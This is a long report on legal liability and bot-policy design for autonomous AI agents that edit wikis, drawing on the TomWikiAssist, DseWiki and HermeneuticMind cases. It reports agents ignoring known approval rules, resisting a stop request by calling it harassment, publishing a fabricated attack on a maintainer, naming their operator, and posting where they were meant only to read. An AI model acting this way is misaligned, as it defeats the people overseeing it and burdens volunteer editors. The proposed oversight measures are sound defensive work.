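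The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people are responsible only for what they could foresee and control. A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having driven while tired. Letting an agent act freely on a site that volunteers maintain is a similar choice, and it requires more care the less predictable the agent is. Operators and software makers also choose how much freedom an agent gets. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, treat this as a deliberate design decision and suggest that insurers could charge more for systems that act more independently.

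Excusing operators for acts they did not foresee would also give them a reason not to supervise their agents. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recommends human supervision partly because it makes the responsible person easier to identify, so it would be strange if operators could avoid responsibility by refusing to supervise. TomWikiAssist's operator, Bryan Jacobs, had stopped reading its articles closely.

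Wiki communities have never excused bot operators for damage they didn't foresee. English Wikipedia holds operators responsible for it, including those of ClueBot NG, a bot that learned from examples much as Matthias described.

Whether an operator could have foreseen an edit depends on how precisely one describes it. Jacobs could hardly have predicted an article on holonic manufacturing, but he could easily have predicted that an agent told to contribute to Wikipedia would edit it, and that some of its edits might break rules he had not checked. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) discusses a similar argument by the legal scholar Anat Lior, who thinks courts could ask whether this general kind of failure was foreseeable. The same reasoning applies to developers, who know that their models sometimes depart from instructions. Yao accepts that the argument helps to establish a duty of care but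 points out that it does not settle how to divide fault between several parties.

Some of the gap remains when it comes to blame. A person who invented the details in the agent's post attacking matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh would have been lying. If the agent's operator had not read the post before it went online, the operator is to blame for leaving the agent unsupervised but not for lying. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the invented details. But somebody can still owe Shambaugh a correction or compensation, and civil courts and bot policies mainly deal with such obligations.

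### Negligence, tools and employees

A negligence claim does not require intent to cause harm. In California, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care in managing their property. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused a kind of harm the law recognises. A careful operator would probably read a wiki's bot policy, restrict what the agent can do and check a sample of its edits. A court could use the policy, though it is not a law, as evidence of what reasonable care means on a wiki.

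Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others, but it does not treat an AI agent as one of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a language model has no legal personality and cannot agree to represent anyone. The book predicts that courts will treat the system as the instrument of the organisation that deploys it, and says that the power to configure, restrict and switch off an agent probably amounts to control. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's overview, finds the same position in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law. The agent's acts therefore count as the operator's, but this doesn't prove that the operator was careless.

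A different approach compares the operator to an employer. Employers are liable for harm their employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. They are generally not liable when an employee abandons the job for personal purposes, which lawyers call a "frolic", but they remain liable for harm done during a smaller departure, called a "detour".

Yao applies this distinction to agents by asking when an agent left its assigned task. In one of the paper's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised it to seek access but had never approved such a payment.

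The comparison with an employee fails if a court excuses the operator, because the victim of an employee's frolic can still sue the employee, while an AI agent has no money and no legal existence. Yao therefore pairs the frolic rule with strict liability for defective products, under which a manufacturer pays even if it was careful. Dickinson Wright rejects the frolic defence because it considers the program only a tool. That view fits wikis better, because an agent has no private purposes in the sense an employee does, and the operator can switch it off.

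Product liability could also apply to the software maker or model developer. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes proposals to hold developers liable for defective design, or to make them give up profits they earned unjustly at others' expense. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed. For an agent on a wiki, a plaintiff might argue that the software should not have published anything without asking its operator first. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers, which would require agents to check the limits on their task and keep logs. A court could use the logs to determine whether the operator, the software or the model caused the agent to depart from the task.

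### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, excludes the simplest version of the responsibility gap as a legal defence. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* points out that the wording covers the model developer, the company that builds the model into a product and the operator.

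The law does not make any of them automatically liable. Defendants can still present evidence that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. Lawmakers added much of this wording in September 2025, after the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system.

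The Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defence. It cited a Canadian case in which Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

AB 316 changes less than its supporters suggest. A company may no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, but it may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Courts will have to separate the two arguments. The nonprofit LASST has already cited the law in its suit against OpenAI.

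### The EU's AI Act and Product Liability Directive

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to providers, who develop AI systems and supply or use them under their own name, and to deployers, who use a system under their authority. People who use AI for personal, non-professional activities do not count as deployers, so a hobbyist who sends an agent to Wikipedia probably does not. Even for companies, most deployer duties, such as assigning trained people to oversee the system, apply only to high-risk uses. These include hiring and law enforcement, but not editing a website.

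The act's transparency rules are more relevant. If an AI system deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. This rule could cover an agent that answers volunteers on a talk page. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, after the main events on DseWiki and English Wikipedia.

The act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI might argue that the exemption applied to its agents on DseWiki, but thousands of posts on somebody else's live website appear to be real-world testing.

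The AI Act lets regulators fine companies but doesn't give victims a claim for damages. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. That leaves national law and the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

The directive counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable if a defect causes damage, even if the manufacturer was careful. A court may presume a defect, or its connection to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or connection is likely. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must also consider the effects of the product's ability to keep learning. Matthias's argument has little force here, because the manufacturer's liability does not depend on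 foreseeing the particular act. A manufacturer may still have a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

The date is one reason the directive would not have helped DseWiki. Another is that it covers products a company supplies to others, and OpenAI was apparently using these agents for its own research. Claims under the directive are also against the maker of a defective product, not an operator who gives a sound product a bad instruction.

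### Whether volunteers' time counts as damage

The DseWiki moderator spent tens of hours removing the agents' posts, but a court might not award compensation for that time. US negligence law mainly covers injury and property damage, and courts often deny compensation for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this limit to businesses that had lost income because of a large gas leak nearby, and volunteers who clean up a wiki usually haven't lost any income.

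Paid work is easier to prove than volunteer work because it leaves bills or payroll records. The Wikimedia Foundation, for example, could calculate the cost of its engineers' time, but it might still face the objection that nobody had damaged its property.

German law is somewhat more open to such claims. Under section 249 of its Civil Code, the owner of a damaged object can claim what a repair would reasonably cost, even after making the repair themselves. A wiki's owner would have difficulty showing that unwanted pages damaged the wiki in this sense, since they added to it and the moderator could delete them.

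The Product Liability Directive covers the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes. Only natural persons can claim, so the Wikimedia Foundation could not. According to the directive's introduction, a victim who can recover the data at no cost has not necessarily suffered a financial loss. This makes damage to a wiki harder to prove, because its page history preserves the earlier text. Unpaid time spent restoring pages might count as a cost, but the directive does not address it.

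According to Greig, Wikimedia complained in October that AI companies' security failures were burdening others, including smaller organisations that may not be able to afford an investigation. Under present law, a wiki is more likely to get a court to order an operator to stop than to recover the cost of the clean-up.

### Four situations

The answer depends on who ran the agent and whether anyone can find them.

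| Situation | Who could have prevented the act | Who can be identified | What the wiki can do | What a court could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator gives a broad instruction (TomWikiAssist) | The operator; the software maker and model developer to a lesser degree | The operator, once he confirmed his name | Block the agent and sanction its operator | Order the operator to stay away; damages are unlikely |
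| The developer runs its own agents, which it meant only to read (DseWiki) | OpenAI | Nobody during the clean-up; OpenAI since September | Delete pages, block addresses or close the wiki to strangers | Hear a claim against OpenAI; damages are doubtful |
| The operator is missing, or the agent gives a false name | The operator; perhaps the company that supplies the model | Possibly the operator, through companies' records | Block the account and treat the name as unconfirmed | Order companies to disclose what they know |
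| The agent runs on a freely downloadable model | The operator; the model's developer only before release | Possibly the operator, through network records | Block the account | Act against the operator; a claim against the developer is difficult |

Jacobs could have prevented TomWikiAssist's edits most easily, by applying for approval or choosing another site. The agent's software could have prompted him for confirmation before publishing, and Anthropic could have trained Claude to follow sites' automation rules more reliably. The agent wrote that it had known about the approval requirement, so a lack of information alone does not explain the edits.

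Comparing Jacobs to an employer could have the odd result of excusing him from the part of the episode that upset the editors most. Writing articles was the agent's job, but nobody is known to have told it to file a complaint against an editor or publish Jacobs's name. If a court treated those acts as a frolic, meaning conduct outside the job for which an employer is not liable, Jacobs would not be responsible for them. If the agent is a tool, he remains responsible.

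Jacobs would have faced a greater legal risk if one of the articles had defamed a living person. Courts recognise damage to someone's reputation as a harm, and it is hard to argue that publishing claims about a person without reading them is careful.

In the DseWiki case, OpenAI trained the model and ran the agents, so it could not shift responsibility to an outside operator. Its best argument is that it apparently intended the agents only to read the web. Forbidding them to post shows some care, but it also makes the posts harder to call unforeseeable, because OpenAI had presumably considered that the agents might try. A court would then ask whether OpenAI tested the restriction and monitored the agents. They posted for four weeks before the main activity stopped, which suggests that monitoring was poor.

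A wiki can block an agent's account without knowing who operates it. If the agent gives a name, that is weak evidence of who the operator is. Editors should not sanction the person named, or search for that person's private accounts, unless the person confirms the connection or other evidence supports it.

A court has more power to find the operator than a wiki does. In the United States, a plaintiff can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order companies to hand over records. The company that supplies the model may have payment details, and an internet provider may know who used an IP address. The plaintiff needs a plausible claim and money for a lawyer, and must act before the companies delete their records, so few wikis would sue over a few bad articles.

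Some agents may have no living operator. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner's death. The paper compares it to a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay for the harm it caused when the court cannot reach its owner. Lawmakers could give such an agent a limited legal status so that a court could seize its funds or shut down its software. This might work for an agent with its own money, but the agents known to have edited wikis have none, and treating them as legal persons would let their operators shift the blame to them.

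If an agent uses a model that a company runs on its own servers, the company can also stop the agent by closing the operator's account, even if it will not tell the wiki who the operator is. Nobody can do this if the operator has downloaded an open-weight model, which is free to download, and the operator can also retrain the model to weaken its safeguards. If the agent runs on a rented server, the server's owner could still shut it down, but an operator with a powerful enough computer doesn't need to rent one.

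The model's developer may be easy to identify but can't stop the agent. In a California case, AB 316 would apply to the developer and to anyone who modified the model. Both could argue that the operator was mainly at fault. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. This protects volunteers and some researchers, but a company does not necessarily qualify just because its model is free to download. A business that builds exempt software into a product it sells can be liable for defects in that software.

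### Liability proposals in the US Senate

Republican Senator Josh Hawley argued at a hearing on 30 September 2026 that AI agents are products and that companies that make them recklessly should pay for the damage. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that his plan would also cover people who use agents recklessly. The next day, he and Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

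MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill with different liability tests for operators and developers. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would be liable, both criminally and civilly, if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. On this description, developers would face the stricter test, because "had reason to know" is easier to prove than knowledge. It is also unclear how an agent can be reckless, since the word normally describes a person who knowingly takes an unjustified risk.

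The bill would do little for most wikis because posting on an open page is probably not hacking. It might cover an attempt to break into a wiki's server or the attempts to misuse Wikimedia's tools.

At the same hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm said that existing hacking laws may be hard to apply to agents because prosecutors must prove intent. He thought ordinary tort law was flexible enough to cover many new cases, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also proposed strict liability for developers and deployers, but only for deaths and serious physical injuries from AI-related cyber incidents, as LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. A separate proposal would let consumers sue for losses from an agent's cyberattack.

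Senate leaders were already negotiating a broader bill in September. It would require AI developers to show that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and would let the commerce secretary send auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). It would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. Depending on the final wording, this could weaken state rules before Congress had put much in their place.

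On 7 October, House Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Her proposal is closer to what a wiki would need, since wikis are usually not the developers' customers. Dickinson Wright noted on 9 November that there was still no federal law on liability for AI agents, and President Trump has repeatedly opposed new AI regulation.

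### Why developers might be the wrong target

A developer often knows little about what an independent operator is doing. The agent that attacked Shambaugh, for example, ran on models from several companies, and each saw only part of its work. If developers had to pay for the harm in such cases, they would have reason to monitor all their customers closely or to refuse many harmless requests. Operators would have less reason to be careful, since developers would cover the cost.

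*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that responsibility lies with the agent software that acts on a bad recommendation, not with the model provider, because the model only returns a recommendation and the software decides whether to carry it out. This is a good reason to look at the software maker, but it exaggerates how much the software decides. In most agents, the software simply passes the model's output to a tool. A developer that sells its model for this purpose knows that the output might not be checked first.

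Yao also raises an economic objection, warning that if courts have no clear way to divide fault, developers could face unpredictable costs that discourage innovation or drive companies to places with weaker laws. Republican senators at the September hearing made a related point about competition with China. Greig reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. But even if the benefits outweigh the harm, that is not a reason for an unpaid moderator to bear the harm when the company could.

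Developers are also better placed to prevent some failures. Anthropic could train a model to stop when a website blocks it, and every wiki would benefit. An individual operator may have neither the skill to do this nor the money to compensate anyone. This argument still applies when a contract shifts responsibility to customers, because the wiki never agreed to the contract. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

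Courts can divide the fault between the operator and the developer. The developer's share should be larger if its model ignored a limit the operator had set, and small or zero if the operator wanted what the agent did. On that basis, Anthropic would bear little responsibility for the decision to skip bot approval, because Jacobs said he would not have stopped it.

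## How bot rules can be adapted to AI agents

A wiki needs rules it can apply while an agent is still editing, whereas a court may take years to decide who was at fault for the edits. Most of bot policy can stay as it is, but it fails where it depends on the bot being a fast program with one fixed task, run by an experienced editor who reads complaints. English Wikipedia is not known to have rewritten its policy for AI agents, but software projects and researchers have worked out much of what a new version would need.

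### Who decides on each edit

Volunteers used to recognise unapproved bots by their speed, but TomWikiAssist edited at a human pace. A better test is whether a person decides on each edit before it goes live. English Wikipedia already uses this test to define bots, so editors would mainly have to clarify in the policy how it applies to agents.

Manita and Amari distinguish four ways of contributing with AI:

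- A person writes with some help from an AI tool.
- An AI system produces the content, and a person reviews and submits it.
- An agent carries out several steps, and a person approves the final submission.
- An agent submits work without a person approving each action.

Under this test, only an agent that submits work by itself would need bot approval. The other uses might still break the rule against AI-generated text in articles.

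Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person approves everything without reading it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) warns of "prompt fatigue", in which people who get too many requests for permission stop checking them. A wiki can't check whether someone read an edit before approving it, but it can treat the edit as that person's own and block someone who keeps approving bad ones.

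### Approving a scope of action

Bryan Jacobs told TomWikiAssist to contribute to whatever it found interesting, and no committee could have reviewed that as a task. A wiki could instead approve a scope: the pages an agent may edit, the changes it may make there and how many it may make in a day.

South and colleagues recommend basing such limits on resources, meaning the files, websites or tools an agent can use, because ordinary software can enforce them even if someone tricks the language model. They consider plain-language instructions too ambiguous to rely on alone. For example, wiki software can enforce "may write only on this report page", but "may correct obvious errors" depends on what the model takes to be obvious. Wikipedia's administrators can already block an account from particular pages. To limit an agent this way, the software would instead need to block it from every page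 outside the approved scope.

Older bots ran the same program after their trial as during it, so the trial was a fair sample of their later work. An agent's behaviour can change whenever its operator switches models, rewrites the instructions or adds a tool. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, used several companies' models in turn and could edit its own personality file. Approval should therefore name the model version, instructions and tools, and lapse when any of them changes. It should also have an end date, because an agent that keeps notes can change even if its operator does nothing. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem with certificates for agents, which could become more outdated the longer an agent runs.

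Companies often replace the models behind their agents, and the volunteers who approve bots would be overwhelmed if every change required a full new request. The volunteers could instead keep a set of test pages on which editors have already agreed the right answers. After a change, the operator would run the agent on those pages again, and the volunteers would review only the results that differed. Some of the pages would have to stay secret so that operators couldn't adjust their agents just to pass the test.

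### A request for an agent that checks citations

Suppose an editor named Marlow wants to run an agent that checks whether sources support the sentences that cite them. Marlow could easily fill in the current bot approval form, but it would omit most of the important information about the agent.

| Item | Marlow's answer | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tag citations in medical articles that do not support the text | How the model decides what counts as support |
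| Software | A link to the code | Which model, instructions and notes determine the result |
| Speed | Up to five edits a minute | How many tags volunteers can check in a day |
| Sources | The web pages that the articles cite | What happens if a page contains hidden instructions for AI agents |
| Trial | 50 edits | Whether the result holds after a change of model |
| Operator | Marlow's account | Who can stop the agent while Marlow is asleep |

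The Bot Approvals Group would probably refuse this request, because unsupervised bots should avoid changes that depend on context. A narrower request might read:

> The agent checks up to 40 medical articles a day. It lists possible problems in a fixed template on one report page and cannot write anywhere else. It uses the model version, instructions and tools named here, and any change to them suspends the approval until a new trial. It pauses when 100 reports are waiting for review or when any editor changes its control page. Marlow answers questions within two days. The approval ends after six months.

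A trial of 50 reports with no mistakes only makes error rates above roughly 6% unlikely. If 6% of the agent's reports were wrong, there would be about a 4.5% chance (0.94 to the power of 50) of finding no mistakes in 50 of them. At 1,000 reports a month, a 6% error rate would mean 60 false alarms. To rule out an error rate above 1% with similar confidence, volunteers would have to check about 300 reports and find no mistakes. They would also have to read some of the citations the agent had passed, to estimate how many bad ones it missed.

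A mistaken report wastes a few minutes of a volunteer's time but leaves the article unchanged, so the narrower request is much easier to approve on limited evidence. Marlow could make a broader request once the agent had a track record.

### A person who answers questions

Jacobs had not declared a Wikipedia account, so editors questioned his agent. The DseWiki moderator had nobody to ask. A revised policy should require a human contact who replies from their own account within a set time, and should forbid the agent from answering for them. Companies could use a shared account, as long as a staff member reads its messages.

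The operator's declared account could be pseudonymous, because editors only need someone who can explain the agent's edits and turn it off. If an agent publishes a name as its operator's, administrators could hide the name until the operator confirms it from that account. This would protect an operator who never agreed to be named, or a stranger the agent named by mistake.

A legal name matters mainly if somebody wants to sue. Chan and colleagues describe "identity binding", in which someone checks the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent without necessarily making it public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only under agreed conditions, much as an internet provider may identify a customer in a criminal investigation. But these records can leak, and the fear of exposure may discourage whistleblowers. A wiki might reasonably ask for identity binding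 from a company whose agents edit thousands of pages, but it would be excessive for Marlow's report page.

### Limits, a stop control and sanctions

English Wikipedia's guideline of about twenty edits a minute would allow a bot about 28,800 edits a day. Nobody could check that many edits by an agent whose mistakes are hard to predict. A limit on unreviewed edits, like the one in Marlow's second request, fits an agent better because the agent has to wait for volunteers to check its work before it continues.

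Many older bots have a stop button, and a revised policy could require one for agents. The agent's software would read a control page before every edit and stop if anyone had changed it. This check has to run in ordinary code outside the language model, because a model might argue with a request to stop. TomWikiAssist, for example, called the editors' stop string harassment. Vandals could also press the button, but pausing an agent does little harm.

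An operator can remove the button from the code, so the wiki also needs its own control. Administrators can block the account or, if the agent has a separate permission to log in, cancel that permission.

A bot's edits already count as its operator's edits. Sanctions should therefore name the operator and cover any agent that person runs, whatever account or model it uses. Otherwise an operator could present a new model as a new editor who had done nothing wrong. Such a sanction is of little use if the operator is unknown, as with HermeneuticMind.

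### How an agent could prove whose it is

The simplest way to identify an agent is by its user-agent label, which Wikimedia already expects programs to send. It has helped with attribution. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that researchers found traffic related to the DseWiki edits from ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's service for fetching web pages. But anyone can send the same label. An agent may also send an ordinary browser's label for an innocent reason, since some pages do not display properly otherwise.

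#### Signed requests

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a label that is much harder to fake. Meunier works for the internet company Cloudflare and Major for Google. Their method, known as Web Bot Auth, works as follows:

1. The company that provides the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address.
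2. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign each request. The signature covers at least the name of the website and the address of the published key, and it has an expiry time.
3. The software sends the signature and the key's address along with the request.
4. The website fetches the published key and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.
5. If the signature is valid, the website knows that someone with a key from that address signed the request. It can then decide whether to allow, limit or block requests with that signature.

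A valid signature does not show who operates an agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission to edit. An agent can abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major designed the signing method for honest programs that want websites to recognise them.

Wikis would have to require more than the basic signature, because it does not cover the content of a request, which would normally contain the text of an edit. Anyone who obtained a signed request could reuse its signature on the same site with different text until the signature expired. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. A wiki could also require the signature to cover the content, which the method allows.

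By September 2026 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, had taken over the proposal. Its draft is a work in progress and expires on 5 March 2027. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a public card on which a provider could state its agent's purpose and how many requests to expect.

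Signatures suit companies better than hobbyists. The draft advises against keys that belong to one person, because websites could use them to track that person. If Jacobs had rented an agent from a company, the agent's signature would have identified only the company.

#### Agent identifiers

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes giving each agent an identifier, which could link its actions to its user, developer and deployer. An accompanying "agent card" could provide further information. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) would give a separate identifier to each running copy of a model, called an instance, because copies can have different users and behave differently. Chan and colleagues later suggested that an identifier could also link an agent to the helpers it starts.

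On DseWiki, such identifiers could have shown how many agents were behind the 3,700 names. They are still a research proposal, and Chan and colleagues point out that they are useful only if other parties recognise them. Identifiers can also expose people to attack, because criminals could use a leaked record of an agent's activity to choose which users to target.

#### Delegated credentials

South and colleagues describe a way to link an agent to the person who sent it. The operator logs in to a service that confirms people's identities and registers the agent there. The operator then signs a delegation token, which is data linking the operator's login to the agent's identifier. The token specifies what the agent may do and when the permission ends, and it can also specify where to check whether the operator has withdrawn it. A website verifies all this before it lets the agent act.

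Wikipedia itself could vouch for the operator, and the token would then show a pseudonymous Wikipedia account instead of a legal name. With such a token, editors would have known from TomWikiAssist's first edit which account was responsible for it, and a name invented by the model would not have passed the check.

Agents often log in as the person they work for, so a website cannot tell the two apart. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that name both. The underlying technology, OAuth 2.0, is already widely used to let one service act in another on a user's behalf. But *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to give consent and passes permission on only once. An agent may hand part of its work to a second agent, and no standard format records this chain of delegation. A project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology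 has identified this as a gap.

#### Agents that do not cooperate

All these methods identify only agents whose operators want to be identified. Most web requests carry no signature, so a wiki that blocked every unsigned request would block nearly all its human readers. Meunier and Major stress that nothing can be concluded about a sender from a missing signature.

However, an agent can misbehave even if its operator cooperates. If the operator's network adds the signature after a request leaves the agent's software, a misbehaving agent cannot leave it out. This would have been useful on DseWiki, where OpenAI apparently did not mean its agents to post at all. Requests sent through someone else's tool, such as Wikimedia's citation tool, would still lose the signature.

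Websites can give operators a reason to cooperate. Petrillo and Müller describe plans for different levels of access to Wikimedia's data, with limits the Foundation can enforce. Identified agents could get a higher limit, which would reward honest operators for signing. The details depend on who writes the standards. Open Future's *Why Wikimedia Needs a Seat at the Agentic AI Foundation* argues that companies are now settling the rules for how agents exchange information, and that Wikimedia should take part.

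### Personhood credentials and anonymous editors

Wikis could also ask people to prove that they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) describes a digital credential that does this without revealing the person's name. An issuer, such as a government, checks each applicant offline, for example in person, and gives each one at most one credential. When someone opens an account, their device proves that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. The website receives a pseudonym that stays the same for that person on that site but is different on every other site. Neither the issuer nor other websites can trace what the person does there.

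If each account needed a credential, a wiki could recognise a blocked user who came back, without knowing who they were. With several issuers, a person might obtain a few credentials, but not thousands. The 3,700 names on DseWiki would have been impossible if each had needed its own credential.

The credential does not show who is typing. Jacobs is a person, so he could have obtained one, opened an account and let his agent use it. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the credentials to limit the scale of deception but not end it.

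If Wikipedia required a credential, the burden would fall mostly on anonymous editors. People can now correct an article without registering. Under the requirement, they would first need an issuer who accepted their documents, and in some countries the only issuer might be the government they were writing about. Cryptography may keep their edits untraceable, but they would have to trust that the issuer had set up the system honestly. Adler and colleagues list fair access and free expression among the main risks. A mistaken block would also do more damage, because a newcomer could not start again with another account.

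If a wiki required credentials only from the operators of agents, other editors would not need them, but an agent posing as a person would avoid the requirement. An operator applying for approval could still use credentials to show, without revealing their name, that the wiki has not already banned them.

### Exclude agents, admit them or let them send alerts

#### Exclusion

Siebenmann (2026), in *You appear to be an AI crawler or using an AI agent*, takes the strictest position. He blocks all AI agents from his technical blog "whether or not there is a human being behind them" because he considers agents the product of abusive data collection and sees no ethical use for them.

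The best argument for banning agents from a wiki is that it saves volunteers' time. They can remove an agent's work without reading all of it, and they don't have to run trials or renew approvals. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits* (2026) quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's Selena Deckelmann as saying that agents pose "challenges that no one has solutions for". Until someone finds solutions, a ban is the cautious choice. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that popular open-source projects largely forbid autonomous agents, even though most of their policies are positive about AI in general.

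A ban gives operators a reason to hide, though. It would have stopped Jacobs only if he had read and obeyed it, and the existing approval rule would also have stopped him if he had read and obeyed that.

#### Admission under approval

The main argument for admitting agents is that honest operators need a way to get approval. If Wikipedia refuses every request, the only agents editing it will be those whose operators did not ask. An approved agent has a defined scope, a known operator, a stop control and a record that others can inspect.

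Korean Wikipedia provides some evidence that a community can manage AI-assisted editing. With support from the association Wikimedia Korea, a volunteer there built WikiVault, which uses a language model mainly to translate articles from English. For *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten WikiVault users and analysed the wiki's public records. Only 55 editors used the tool in its first ten months, but they produced 11.1% of the wiki's new articles and 27% of all added text with it.

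Editors have to switch WikiVault on in their settings, which its developers intended as a hurdle. The software labels every edit made with the tool, and users see a notice that they must review the result. Even so, users began creating articles faster than the community could review them. Editors organised extra reviewing and later limited the tool's use.

A person chooses and publishes each WikiVault article, so WikiVault is not an autonomous agent. Its developers released it without first asking the whole community because they expected a long and unproductive argument about AI. The case therefore supports labels and limits more than approval in advance. Song and colleagues measured the articles' length, readership and later edits, none of which directly shows whether the articles were accurate. One interviewee became a co-author, although the figures come from public data. The most useful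 finding for other wikis is that 55 mostly experienced editors put a strain on reviewers, even though each editor controlled what they published. Agents working alone could cause that strain much sooner.

A few software projects are starting to accept contributions from AI agents. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* describes one that lifted its ban on AI-generated pull requests and wrote guidance for agents instead. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) proposes a file of rules for agents to read before they start, with points at which a person must confirm the work. This might prevent honest mistakes, but TomWikiAssist wrote that it had known about the approval rule and gone ahead anyway.

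#### Alerts without editing

Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales does not trust AI enough to let it edit directly, but he told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, according to eNCA's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*.

This leaves the decision and the wording to a person. An agent can search more sources than any volunteer, and if it is wrong, the article stays as it was. The arrangement also satisfies editors who want people to write the encyclopedia however accurate the models become.

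Alerts still take volunteers' time, and a thousand poor ones would be a nuisance. An agent that posts alerts on a wiki is also editing it, so it would need approval and a limit on how many it posts. Wikipedia could collect the alerts on separate pages, as in Marlow's second request, so that editors who did not want them could ignore them.

Alerts are currently the most defensible option for articles, because nobody has shown that an autonomous agent can write reliably enough to save volunteers more work than it creates. Approving agents to edit directly makes more sense for narrow tasks whose results are quick to check, such as repairing dead links. A wiki with too few people to run trials or read reports can still reasonably exclude agents.

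### What would have helped in each case

Some of the measures would have achieved far more than others in the known cases. The entries in this table are estimates, because nobody has tested the measures on those agents.

| Measure | TomWikiAssist | HermeneuticMind | DseWiki | OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia's sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rule on who decides | Might have persuaded Jacobs to apply | No effect without proof of an agent | No effect | Little effect |
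| Approval of a scope | Would have narrowed the edits, if he had applied | No effect | No effect | No effect, since nobody applied |
| Human contact | Would have shortened the dispute | No effect unless the operator answered | Could have ended the edits weeks earlier | Would have shortened the investigation |
| Limit for each account | Little effect at a human pace | Unclear | Little effect with 3,700 names | No effect on downloads |
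| Stop control | Would have replaced the stop string | No effect unless the operator installed it | Could have stopped the agents on the first day the moderator noticed | Could have stopped the downloads, if it covered them |
| Signed requests | Would have helped if he had signed | No effect | Would have pointed to OpenAI at once | Would have made the traffic easy to recognise and limit |
| Personhood credential for every editor | No effect, since he could have got one | Would have made a return harder | Would have stopped nearly all the edits | Would have stopped most edits but not downloads |

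Most of the measures would have worked only with the operator's help. This matters less for TomWikiAssist and OpenAI's agents, because their operators might have followed a clear procedure if one had existed. Jacobs, who ran TomWikiAssist, answered journalists' questions openly, and OpenAI showed no sign of wanting to fill a German wiki with cancer statistics. HermeneuticMind's operator, if there was one, would probably have ignored all the rules, and administrators would still have had to judge the account by its edits.

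### Wikis without active administrators

A wiki with one part-time moderator cannot run an approval process, so it has to rely on settings that protect it automatically. The available settings vary by wiki software, and a moderator using an older program may need help from the company or volunteer that hosts the site.

| Setting | Likely effect on DseWiki | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only, with editing closed | No edits at all | Visitors cannot correct mistakes until someone reopens the wiki |
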